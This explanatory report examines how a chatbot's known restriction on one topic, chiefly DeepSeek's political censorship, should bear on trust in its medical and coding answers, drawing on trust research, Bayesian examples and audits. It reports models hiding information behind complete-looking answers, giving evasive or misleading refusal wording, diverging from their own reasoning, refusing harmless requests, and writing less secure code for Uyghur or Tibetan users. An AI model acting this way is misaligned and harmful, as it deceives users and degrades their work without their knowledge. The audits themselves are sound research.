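# How a Known Restriction on One Topic Changes Trust in an AI Model's Other Answers

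## What counts as a restriction, and what it means to trust a model

AI chatbots take questions on almost any subject, but most do not answer freely on all of them. A developer may have trained the underlying model to decline, a law may require it, or the company that runs the service may have added a filter. Many users know about such limits because they have read about them or run into one. It is much less clear how that knowledge affects their trust in the chatbot on unrelated subjects, or how it should.

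DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that drew a worldwide audience in January 2025, has a simple example of a restriction. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that when users asked its R1 model about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, text about the 1989 massacre began to appear. It was then replaced by the message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

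Suppose the same user then asks DeepSeek about a medicine. The Online Journalism Awards' *My mom and Dr. DeepSeek* summarises a report by the journalist Viola Zhou about her mother, a 57-year-old kidney transplant patient in eastern China. Her mother cut her dose of immunosuppressants, the drugs that keep the body from rejecting a new organ, after DeepSeek suggested it. American kidney specialists who read the transcripts found the advice full of dangerous errors. The account does not link those errors to censorship. A user who had watched the Tiananmen answer disappear would still have to decide whether that should affect their trust in DeepSeek's advice about the dose.

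That decision raises the questions of whether people do trust the medical answer less and whether they should. Both questions matter for safety because users are often the only people who see a given answer and could notice a problem with it.

### Reasons for a restriction

In this report, a restriction is a limit that a developer, a law or an operator (the company running the service) sets on what a model will say about a topic. The reasons for these limits vary considerably.

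Safety rules are probably the most familiar kind of restriction. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) give the stock example of a user who asks how to build a bomb and gets the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that".

Legal censorship explains the Tiananmen deletion. Article 4 of China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set basic safety requirements for these services since 1 November 2025. According to a secondary summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a service must refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 test questions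 that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of 300 legitimate questions. If those figures are right, the regulator wants a narrow restriction that blocks the listed topics and leaves the others open. However, these thresholds measure only whether the model replies, so a wrong answer about a medicine can still pass.

Companies also have interests of their own. Meyer notes that OpenAI has banned users for asking ChatGPT how its models work, presumably to protect commercial secrets. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the social network X suspended Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after Grok accused the United States and Israel of genocide in Gaza. The motive is harder to judge in that case, because an outsider could attribute the suspension to politics, commercial worry or a content rule.

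Finally, a model may decline to answer because it lacks knowledge. This is called abstention, and strictly speaking it is not a restriction, since no rule forbids the answer. A warning that an answer may be unreliable is closely related. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the output of a program that classifies skin lesions. Each melanoma score came with a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those in the training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the reliability score was 11. The program still gave its verdict, so the low reliability score was a warning and not a refusal, but much like an abstention, it indicated that the case was unfamiliar to the program.

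Abstention belongs in the list because users often cannot tell it from a rule. Futurism reported that when a user asked DeepSeek about criticisms of the Chinese government, it replied, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet". The wording suggests a gap in ability, but Chinese law is a much better explanation. The chatbots that Reporters Without Borders tested for *Controlling information in the age of AI* similarly said they were unable to answer "for the time being" when asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017.

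People disagree about how much the reason for a restriction should count. Users who defend Chinese models often point out that American companies restrict theirs too, and ChinaFile grants that the techniques look alike. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago told ChinaFile that the comparison is a false equivalence. In her view, American restrictions mostly serve safety and are in principle open to public debate, while Chinese users have nowhere to appeal. The disagreement matters for trust because a refusal to answer about bombs and a refusal to answer about Tiananmen can look identical but give a user quite different reasons to doubt the model's next answer.

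### Open and hidden restrictions

A restriction is open when the user can see it, as with a refusal or a published rule, and hidden when the answer shows no sign of it, as with a silent omission or a slanted or false reply.

Some open restrictions are harder to recognize than others. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues asked five Chinese services 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese. In DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, an answer sometimes appeared for a moment before an error message replaced it. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen produced an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a content security warning. Baidu's chatbot cut answers off, sometimes after a word or two, which a user could easily mistake for a browser fault. When DeepSeek blocked a question before writing anything, users could not tell from the screen whether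 a filter or the model's training had produced the refusal.

Hidden restrictions leave the user with an answer that looks complete. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Qwen is a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Airbnb and Uber use it. ChinaFile describes how the China Media Project, a US research group, used tricky prompts to make Qwen3 list the points it would follow when asked about China's international reputation. One was to avoid negative or critical statements. Someone who asked the question normally would have seen the answer but not the list.

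One model can show both kinds of restriction on the same topic. DW asked DeepSeek about the camps in Xinjiang, where Beijing has interned members of the Uyghur minority. The Chinese reply called them vocational training centres with wide public support. The English reply was 677 words long and used terms such as "mass detention", but it disappeared two seconds later. On this evidence, only the English-speaking user learned that a restriction existed.

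Hidden restrictions may well be the more common kind. When researchers at the University of Southern California gave DeepSeek R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, fewer than 2 per cent ended in a hard stop, and one of the researchers told ChinaFile that evasive or propaganda-like answers were more pervasive. China Media Project (2025) found that an updated R1 had moved further in this direction, giving stock replies that evade the question and read like official statements. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha found in September 2026 that more recent models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still mixed refusals with deflection and official doctrine.

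Slanted answers alone do not prove that anyone restricted a model. Osmonbekov (2026) reports research in which the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in training data. This is source bias, a leaning towards one side that can arise without a developer choosing it.

A restriction on one version of a model also may not apply to others with the same name. When *Fortune* ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, it answered questions about both Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It declined to answer only when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. Someone who has heard that "DeepSeek is censored" therefore knows something about the official app but less about a copy running elsewhere.

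### Trust, reliance and the beliefs beneath them

Most research on trust in machines starts from a review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The transplant patient was in such a situation because she could not check the advice herself and stood to lose a kidney.

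Reliance is what a person does with an answer, whether they accept it, check it or ignore it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A person may trust a system but have no time to use it. People also use systems without trusting them. Zhou's mother knows that DeepSeek makes mistakes but keeps using it because she can consult it for as long as she likes, while her specialist gives her five minutes.

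*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports an experiment in which trust and reliance changed differently. Its 82 participants controlled the lights in a simulated smart home with four automated parts, one of which dropped from 100 to 60 per cent reliability halfway through. When a single voice assistant spoke for the whole house, participants' trust shifted for every part, but they reduced their use of only the faulty one. Whether the fault seemed to affect the whole system therefore depended on whether one looked at trust or use, and the same problem could arise in any study of restrictions that measures only one of them.

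Several beliefs sit beneath the attitude. Lee and See, drawing on earlier work on trust between people, list ability, integrity and benevolence. For chatbots a slightly different division is more useful:

- competence, meaning whether the model can produce a correct answer;
- honesty, meaning whether what it presents as true or complete really is its best answer;
- bias, meaning whether its answers lean towards one side.

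Lee and See don't list bias separately. It is closest to benevolence, which for a machine they trace to the purpose its designers intended. Bias is distinct from the other two items on their list because a source can know its subject, say nothing false and still favour one party, as a barrister does in court.

The deleted Tiananmen answer affects these beliefs unequally. It is weak evidence against competence, since the text was on the screen before it disappeared. It counts more heavily against honesty, because "beyond my current scope" is a poor description of what happened. It also shows plainly whose interests the service has to respect. A question about a dose depends mostly on competence, so the deletion should matter little to the patient, but people may not keep these beliefs separate. Lee and See point out that users guess how a system works from its designers' intent, and then guess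 how well it performs from how it works. A user who thinks "they built this to please the government" can therefore come to doubt its medical advice without having seen a bad medical answer.

### Calibration

Whether such a change in trust helps depends on how reliable the model is. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust." They also define "functional specificity" as the degree to which trust depends on the record of each function rather than that of the whole system.

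An invented example shows why specificity matters. Suppose a model gives a correct and complete answer to 40 in 100 questions on Chinese politics and 90 in 100 on medicine, and a user initially expects 80 in both. The user overestimates the model by 40 points on politics and underestimates it by 10 on medicine, an average gap of 25. The table gives the average gap after three possible reactions to seeing the deleted answer, and repeats the calculation for a model that gets only 50 in 100 medical questions right.

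| User's expectation afterwards | Average gap if medicine is really 90 | Average gap if medicine is really 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80 in both domains | 25 | 35 |
| Falls to 40 in politics only | 5 | 15 |
| Falls to 40 in both domains | 25 | 5 |

With the better medical model, a user who loses trust across the board is no better off, because they now misjudge its medical answers instead of its political ones. With the worse one, the same blanket distrust gives the best result of the three, though more by luck than by insight, since the user cannot tell from the restriction alone which model they have.

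Real users find calibration difficult even with help. Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned about the skin-lesion program before they judged 15 cases. Telling people that a small rotation or blur could greatly change the program's output affected how well their case-by-case ratings matched its performance. The match did not improve steadily as they practiced over the 15 cases.

### Four possible responses

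A user who learns that a model is restricted on one topic can respond in four ways to its answers on other topics. Most of the evidence about how people respond is indirect, because no known experiment has measured users' trust in a model's other answers after they were told of such a restriction.

Trust may not change at all. ChinaFile quotes DeepSeek users on Reddit who were tired of hearing about Tiananmen, one of whom wrote "I would just like some computer plz". Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses mostly need a chatbot for questions like "Where is my order?". These remarks are about reliance, meaning willingness to use the product. The speakers had also known about the censorship for some time and may have already allowed for it.

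A known restriction on one topic may lower trust in a model's answers on every topic. Lopez and colleagues call this pattern system-wide trust, in which a fault in one part lowers confidence in all of them. Wang supports this view by arguing that political censorship shapes the material a model learns from, so false information can leak into subjects unrelated to politics. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an East Asia Forum article that also ties censorship to distrust of Chinese models among governments and users. But government bans are doubtful evidence for this link, because ChinaFile attributes them largely to worries about user data and national security.

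Trust may fall only in domains related to the restriction. This resembles what Lopez and colleagues call component-specific trust, where people judge each part on its own record, except that the user has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. Some medical questions may be related to the restriction while others are not. The sensitive questions in the University of Southern California test included some on the COVID-19 pandemic, so a user might sensibly doubt DeepSeek on the early handling of the outbreak but accept what it says about the dose of a common painkiller.

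A refusal may even raise trust in a model's other answers. A user could assume that the service declines when it should, and that any answer it does give has passed some kind of check. That would be reasonable after a true abstention and much less so after censorship, but the wording of a refusal can make the two hard to tell apart. The DeepSeek reply that Futurism reported went on to suggest chatting about "math, coding, and logic problems instead", which a user could easily read as a list of the things the model is good at.

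## Theory: what a rational user should infer from a restriction

How much trust a user should lose after a refusal depends on what probably caused it. A user can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. For example, the user who watched DeepSeek's Tiananmen answer disappear may now have a question about a medicine. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real model.

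### A worked example

Suppose the user considers two possibilities. Interference with the model may be narrow, so that it affects only the restricted political topic and 90 per cent of answers in other domains are correct. Or it may be broad, so that it also affects other domains and only 60 per cent of answers there are correct. If the user initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the interference is broad, the expected reliability of a medical answer is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84 per cent.

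The model now refuses a political question. The user thinks that a model with narrow interference would refuse it 30 per cent of the time and a model with broad interference 90 per cent. Out of 100 such models, 80 would have narrow interference, and 24 of those would refuse. The other 20 would have broad interference, and 18 of those would refuse. So 18 of the 42 models that refuse, or 43 per cent, would have broad interference. Expected reliability in medicine falls to 77 per cent.

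The table repeats the calculation for other things the user might observe.

| What the user observes | Probability if narrow | Probability if broad | Belief in broad interference afterwards | Expected reliability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% | 84% |
| The model refuses | 30% | 90% | 43% | 77% |
| The model answers | 70% | 10% | 3% | 89% |
| The user catches a deliberate falsehood | 5% | 50% | 71% | 69% |
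| The model refuses because a law makes every model refuse | 95% | 95% | 20% | 84% |

The falsehood lowers trust more than the refusal does because it is ten times as likely under broad interference as under narrow, while the refusal is only three times as likely. These figures are called likelihood ratios. When a law makes every model refuse, the refusal's ratio is one, and the user learns nothing about this particular model. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) calls such evidence "neutral" and shows that a signal leaves every possible starting belief unchanged only if it is equally likely whatever the truth is.

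If a refusal should lower trust, an answer to the same question should raise it. Otherwise the user could predict before asking that their trust would fall, and should have lowered it already. Similarly, people who already know that DeepSeek censors a topic have no reason to trust the model less when it refuses another question on it.

The effect also depends on the user's starting belief. A user who initially sees only a 5 per cent chance of broad interference raises it to 14 per cent after the refusal, and expected reliability falls by less than three points. Even the larger fall, from 84 to 77 per cent, may not change what a sensible person does. At either level, a transplant patient should still ask a doctor before changing a dose, while the model may be reliable enough for a first draft of an email.

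A refusal can also raise trust. Suppose the user is instead deciding whether a model is careful (90 per cent reliable) or careless (60 per cent reliable), and again starts with a 20 per cent belief that it is the worse kind. The user asks about an obscure drug interaction. A careful model abstains 80 per cent of the time because it lacks the knowledge, while a careless one abstains only 20 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. If the model abstains, the user's belief that it is careless drops to 6 per cent and its expected reliability rises to 88 per cent.

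### What a legal requirement leaves open

Real laws rarely fit the last row of the table exactly. China's come fairly close because they apply to a whole industry. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from China's National Technical Committee 260, includes guidelines on how to answer questions about the country's political system and history. When a Chinese service follows such a rule, its reply is weak evidence of how it differs from its Chinese competitors. The reply can still be poor, so the user has good reason to distrust the service on that topic.

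The row also assumes that the user already knew about the law. A user who first learns of it from a refusal may reasonably revise their view of every model it covers. That user needs to know whether the law makes medical answers worse in general, and cannot find out by comparing two models under the same law.

Developers may also refuse more than the law demands. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a developer runs a compliance risk whenever prohibited content remains available, so a wide ban can be safer for the developer than a precise one. They found that Chinese models refused some requests for help with mild political criticism, even though the models could distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people when asked to classify the requests. Such extra refusals reflect a developer's own choices, so a user can learn something from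 them about how that developer handles risk, which they could not learn from refusals required of every competitor.

### Causes that reach other domains

In the worked example, expected reliability in the other domain is always 90 minus 30 times the probability of broad interference, where 30 is the number of percentage points by which broad interference lowers reliability there. If broad interference did not affect arithmetic, the refusal would give the user no reason to doubt the model's sums, even if it made them distrust its political answers. The common-cause condition is therefore that a restriction is evidence about another domain only if it has a cause that also affects that domain.

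A refusal can lower expected reliability more on some topics than on others. Suppose broad interference would cut reliability from 90 to 30 per cent on the early handling of the COVID-19 outbreak, but only from 90 to 85 per cent on the dose of a common painkiller. After the same refusal, expected reliability falls from 78 to 64 per cent on the outbreak and from 89 to 88 per cent on the painkiller.

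Some causes plausibly meet the condition, such as the censored training material in Yaqiu Wang's argument. A developer that is willing to deceive users about politics might also deceive them about its product's safety record. Other causes affect only the restricted topic. For example, a filter that scans finished answers for banned names can delete a paragraph about Tiananmen without changing what the model has learned about kidneys.

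The location of the restriction therefore matters. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the software around a model, which affect only the provider's own service, from restrictions in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which carry over to every copy. They could not separate the two in their experiments. Location is also only a rough guide to how broad a restriction is, because training can teach a model to refuse one topic and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

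Their experiments do give some evidence on how narrow the refusals are. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so the same request was about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. General caution would not produce that difference, so at least part of the cause is specific to Chinese politics.

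In a broader comparison, Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243), and without GPT-4o and Gemini the estimate fell to -0.9 points. These results do not settle whether the Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics or refuse more of everything. They also cover only refusals, and a model that refuses requests on only one topic could still give poor answers on others.

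### Why some carry-over is rational

Users should judge each new task afresh only if their experience of one task gives no information about the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) say in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that rational users could be expected to reset their beliefs for each new task, because a multipurpose system's performance can vary between tasks. But variation alone doesn't justify resetting, since performance can vary between tasks and still have something in common. Participants in their study did not reset, as the section on experiments with several tasks describes.

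Suppose that a model's reliability in each domain is the sum of two parts. One is common to the whole system and reflects things like the quality of its training and the honesty of its developer. The other is specific to the domain. The user is unsure of both. Let G be the variance of their belief about the common part, a measure of how unsure they are, and let S be the variance for the specific part, which is the same size in every domain. The share of the uncertainty that two domains have in common is

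c = G / (G + S).

If political answers turn out to be d points worse than expected, the user's best estimate for medicine should fall by c × d points. (This is exact if the beliefs follow normal, bell-shaped distributions.) For example, if a user expected 80 per cent reliability in both domains and finds only 40 per cent in politics, d is 40. If S is four times G, then c is 0.2 and the medical estimate falls by 8 points, to 72. If G and S are equal, it falls by 20 points, to 60. It should stay at 80 only if G is zero, meaning that the user is already certain about the common part.

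The user should make a smaller adjustment if they know why the political answers were poor. Suppose they learn that a rule about politics accounts for 35 of the 40 missing points. Only 5 points remain unexplained, so with c at 0.2 the medical estimate falls by 1 point. A published rule can therefore protect trust in other domains if the user believes that the rule explains the poor answers.

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea in more detail for robots. One of its models treats trust as a function that assigns each task a probability of success. After a person sees the robot succeed or fail at one task, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the whole function, with larger changes for more similar tasks. Similarity falls exponentially with the squared distance between two tasks on a map derived from verbal descriptions.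 A person who sees a robot fail to pick up a bottle should therefore lose more trust in its ability to pick up a can than in its ability to cross a room.

Judging by task similarity works for ability but less well for restrictions, because Soh and colleagues assume that robots do not intentionally deceive. Their model would predict little carry-over of trust between politics and medicine, since the tasks are so different, but a developer's dishonesty could affect both. A user who catches a deliberate falsehood needs to consider who had a motive to deceive them, and similarity between the two subjects is a poor guide to that.

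### One source or several

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2002), addresses a related problem, in which a scientist does not know whether an instrument works. In their model, an instrument either always reports the truth or is a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth. When one instrument takes several measurements, they all depend on the same unknown reliability, so each result can change how far the scientist trusts the others. If the measurements come from independent instruments, a fault in one is no evidence of a fault in another, because each instrument has its own reliability.

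Their example of an archaeological dating technique shows why carry-over can be sensible. An archaeologist tests the technique on objects with a date chiselled into them. Suppose she starts with a 50 per cent belief that it is reliable, and that a reliable technique always gives the right date while an unreliable one does so half the time. One correct result raises her belief to 67 per cent, and a second raises it to 80. She can then put more trust in the technique's date for an object with no inscription, without going back to her initial 50 per cent.

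It is better to treat the model that writes a chatbot's answers and the filter that deletes some of them as two systems, even though they look like one because every answer appears in the same window.

The instrument model is too strict for chatbots. It assumes that an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomizer, so a single false report proves that it is a randomizer and makes all its other reports worthless. But a chatbot can give a false account of a massacre and a correct account of a drug. The model also cannot represent a refusal, because it allows only positive or negative reports. The worked example avoids both problems by allowing degrees of reliability and treating the refusal as evidence.

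Users can calibrate a chatbot by testing it on questions with known answers, and this can help them recover from excessive distrust. Bovens and Hartmann require the test cases to be of roughly the same kind as the case in question, so a user who is worried about medical answers should test the model on medicine. In the worked example, a correct medical answer has a probability of 90 per cent under narrow interference and 60 per cent under broad interference. After the refusal, three correct answers lower the belief in broad interference from 43 to 18 per cent, slightly below its level before the refusal. After a deliberate falsehood, the same recovery takes six correct answers. A wrong medical answer is four times as likely under broad interference as under narrow, so it is stronger evidence of broad interference than the refusal was.

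To check a chatbot's answers, users need to know the right ones, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't. Asking a second chatbot is an imperfect substitute. Bovens and Hartmann show that when the second source is doubtful and the claim is implausible, agreement between the two can make the first source less credible, because both gave the same odd answer.

### When silence is bad news

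A refusal can also lead a user to guess what the model would otherwise have said. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, examines this kind of guess using the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside. He cannot lie about the number, because the buyer can count the apples later, but he may stay silent.

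If the box held three apples, the seller could say "at least three" and get a better price than he would by saying nothing. The same is true for any other number above zero, so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Likewise, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because if he had seven he would have said "at least seven". Because buyers will reason this way, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

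Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and can conceal any of them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

Applied to a chatbot, the argument implies that a truthful answer about Tiananmen would be unwelcome to someone with power over the service. This does not show that the chatbot's medical answers are wrong unless the common-cause condition also holds. The argument would apply directly to medicine if a developer published its model's test results for coding and law but withheld the medical ones. Users could then reasonably suspect that the medical results were poor.

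The argument depends on conditions that chatbots often fail to meet, including that disclosure costs nothing. Grossman also considers the case where proving a product's quality would cost more than the difference in value between the best and worst versions. All sellers then stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them apart. For an AI company, a frank political answer might lead to a fine or the loss of a licence, which a company with an excellent medical model would be as keen to avoid as one with a poor model. Grossman shows that a full warranty can replace disclosure in such cases because it protects the buyer whatever the product's quality. A developer that promised to compensate users for harmful medical errors would give them similar protection, whatever its model refused to say about politics.

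A ban on disclosure makes silence weaker evidence that the truth is embarrassing. Suppose that the truth about some topic is equally likely to be embarrassing or harmless, and that a developer who is free to speak withholds only embarrassing answers. Silence then proves that the truth is embarrassing. If there is an even chance that a rule forbids any answer, silence raises the probability of an embarrassing truth only from 50 to 67 per cent. If the user is certain that such a rule exists, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The user may still wonder why a government would ban the topic, but that concerns the government's motives rather than the model's quality.

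The same figures apply to abstention if there is an even chance that the model does not have the answer. Unlike Grossman's buyers, who know that the seller has counted the apples, a chatbot's users usually cannot tell whether it has an answer to withhold.

Limited space weakens the argument further. Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes only that each missing piece is no better than the worst one reported. A chatbot's short answer about a medicine also has to leave things out, so omitting a side effect is much weaker evidence of concealment than refusing to answer.

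### When the user does not know that anything is missing

The disclosure argument fails if the receiver does not notice the silence. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, and can even verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." A chatbot user can detect withholding when a restriction is open, but seldom when it is hidden, as with omissions and evasive answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, counts both as censorship. The section on biased and incomplete sources describes how people react to silence in experiments.

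A developer that refuses openly therefore gives users a reason to trust it less, but it may lose no trust if it removes the same information without notice. In the worked example, the open refusal lowers expected reliability by seven points, while an undetected omission leaves it unchanged. If the omission makes the reply look like a full answer, expected reliability rises to 89 per cent.

Users can sometimes detect a hidden slant from a series of answers without catching any single falsehood. Bovens and Hartmann's randomizer can represent a slanted model because it can favour one kind of report. Suppose a user is 80 per cent confident that a model reports honestly on a government's record. They ask about several separate policies, each equally likely to have succeeded or failed. An honest model would give a favourable answer half the time, and a slanted one would do so 90 per cent of the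 time whatever the facts. The user's confidence should fall to 69 per cent after one favourable answer and to 17 per cent after five in a row. This reasoning requires the user to ask several questions and have some idea of how often an honest answer would be favourable. Someone who asks about one policy and then asks about their prescription would have little chance of noticing the slant.

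## Audits: does a restriction on one topic predict worse answers on others?

How much a user should distrust a politically restricted model's answers on medicine or coding depends on how well such models do in those fields. An ideal test would compare two copies of one model, with and without the restriction, on the same questions unrelated to the restricted topic. Outside researchers seldom have both copies, so they usually compare models from different countries, or one model's answers on different topics, and then have to consider what else could explain the gaps.

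### Refusals and errors on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked pages of the Chinese Wikipedia. They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations. They counted refusals and "completely inaccurate" replies, meaning those that missed the key components of the correct answer. A reply about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, had to identify it as a novel and name its author.

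The table shows the results for questions in Chinese, averaged over the settings tested. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming that the inaccuracy rates are shares of all replies, including refusals. That assumption fits the number of observations in the paper's regression.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of questions answered |
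|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

The three models that refused most were also wrong more often when they did answer. Within Chinese politics, then, open refusals are a fair but rough sign that a model's other answers are less reliable. BaiChuan, for example, refused far more questions than DeepSeek but made fewer complete errors, so a user who judged the two by their refusals would have ranked them in the wrong order.

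Some of the errors would be hard for a newcomer to spot. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

Thirty of the 145 questions were less sensitive because Chinese sources discuss their topics openly, at least from the official viewpoint. These topics included the 1911 revolution, the law against domestic violence and several national leaders. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap between them and the American models narrowed. In their supplement, Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek's answers to the thirty questions averaged about 590 characters, longer than those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

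This suggests that the restriction depends on the topic. If the Chinese models were weaker overall, or built for customers with different tastes, they should have done worse on all 145 questions. However, the thirty questions are mostly about Chinese politics and history, and Pan and Xu compared only refusals and answer length on them. The results don't show whether the answers were correct, and they don't cover medicine.

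Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and that training data could explain part of the gap, since decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet. However, they found that switching a model from Chinese to English changed its refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, dates from before China's rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins may also explain its low refusal rate. Four models is also a small sample, given that 611 generative AI services had registered with the Chinese regulator by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

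A restriction can also block answers to questions that few people would call political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may be the reason. A tourist who got this reply would miss useful advice but would not be misinformed. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

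### What DeepSeek leaves out

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, the University of Southern California audit mentioned earlier, looked for restrictions that do not show up as refusals. DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could check whether the answer left out anything in the reasoning. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. They added 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as global warming and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

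Of the 646 prompts, 12 ended in a hard stop. In another 72, about 11 per cent, the model discussed the topic in its reasoning but left every word that named it out of its answer. This kind of hidden restriction was therefore six times as common as the open kind, and it was most frequent on legal institutions, politics and historical events.

The researchers found no case of either kind among the 20 comparison topics, the 22 prompts on technology and science or the 15 on the environment and rural life. This is the best evidence in the audit that DeepSeek's restriction is narrow, although the groups are small. If R1 dropped the topic in 10 per cent of technology and science answers, a sample of 22 would still show no cases about one time in ten.

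For a finer measure, the researchers had another DeepSeek model, V3, write the answer that R1's reasoning seemed to lead to, then measured how much R1's actual answer differed from it in wording. The differences were significantly larger than in the comparison group for three subjects: social issues, the environment, and COVID-19 and public health. So the environmental answers stayed on topic but still departed from the reasoning.

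The public health result may not apply to ordinary medical questions, because all 103 of those prompts came from censored news and concern matters like the handling of the pandemic, not the dose of a drug. The audit counted shared words and did not check whether the answers were true, so an honest answer in different words would score badly. Some of the difference may also reflect how the two models usually answer.

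### Where the blocking sits

China's rules cover both the material AI providers train on and what their services display. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their filters.

Some blocking happens in the service around the model. In the DeepSeek audit, the company's interface rejected four prompts with a message about risky content. Pan and Xu found that services can act on a whole conversation or a user's account, not just a single reply. For instance, Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the earlier conversation from their history.

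Some blocking is part of the model itself. The American security company CrowdStrike tested R1's published weights, without DeepSeek's app or filters, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some cases it planned the program in detail and then replied only that it could not help. American and European models almost always wrote the code.

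Some of DeepSeek's political restrictions therefore come from training. Unlike a filter in the app, training could meet the common-cause condition, but this does not show that it harmed anything else.

### Political words in coding requests

CrowdStrike's main experiment comes closer to testing that. The company wrote 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography. It then told R1 who the code was for, with phrases like "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These phrases had no bearing on the programming. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 variations, or 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the security of each program. When a person scored 85 of the programs as a check, that model was right about which were vulnerable 91 per cent of the time.

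When the request contained no such phrase, 19 per cent of R1's programs had serious enough security flaws to count as vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent. The relative increase is 43 per cent, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

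In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked and looked finished, but it had no real login control, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

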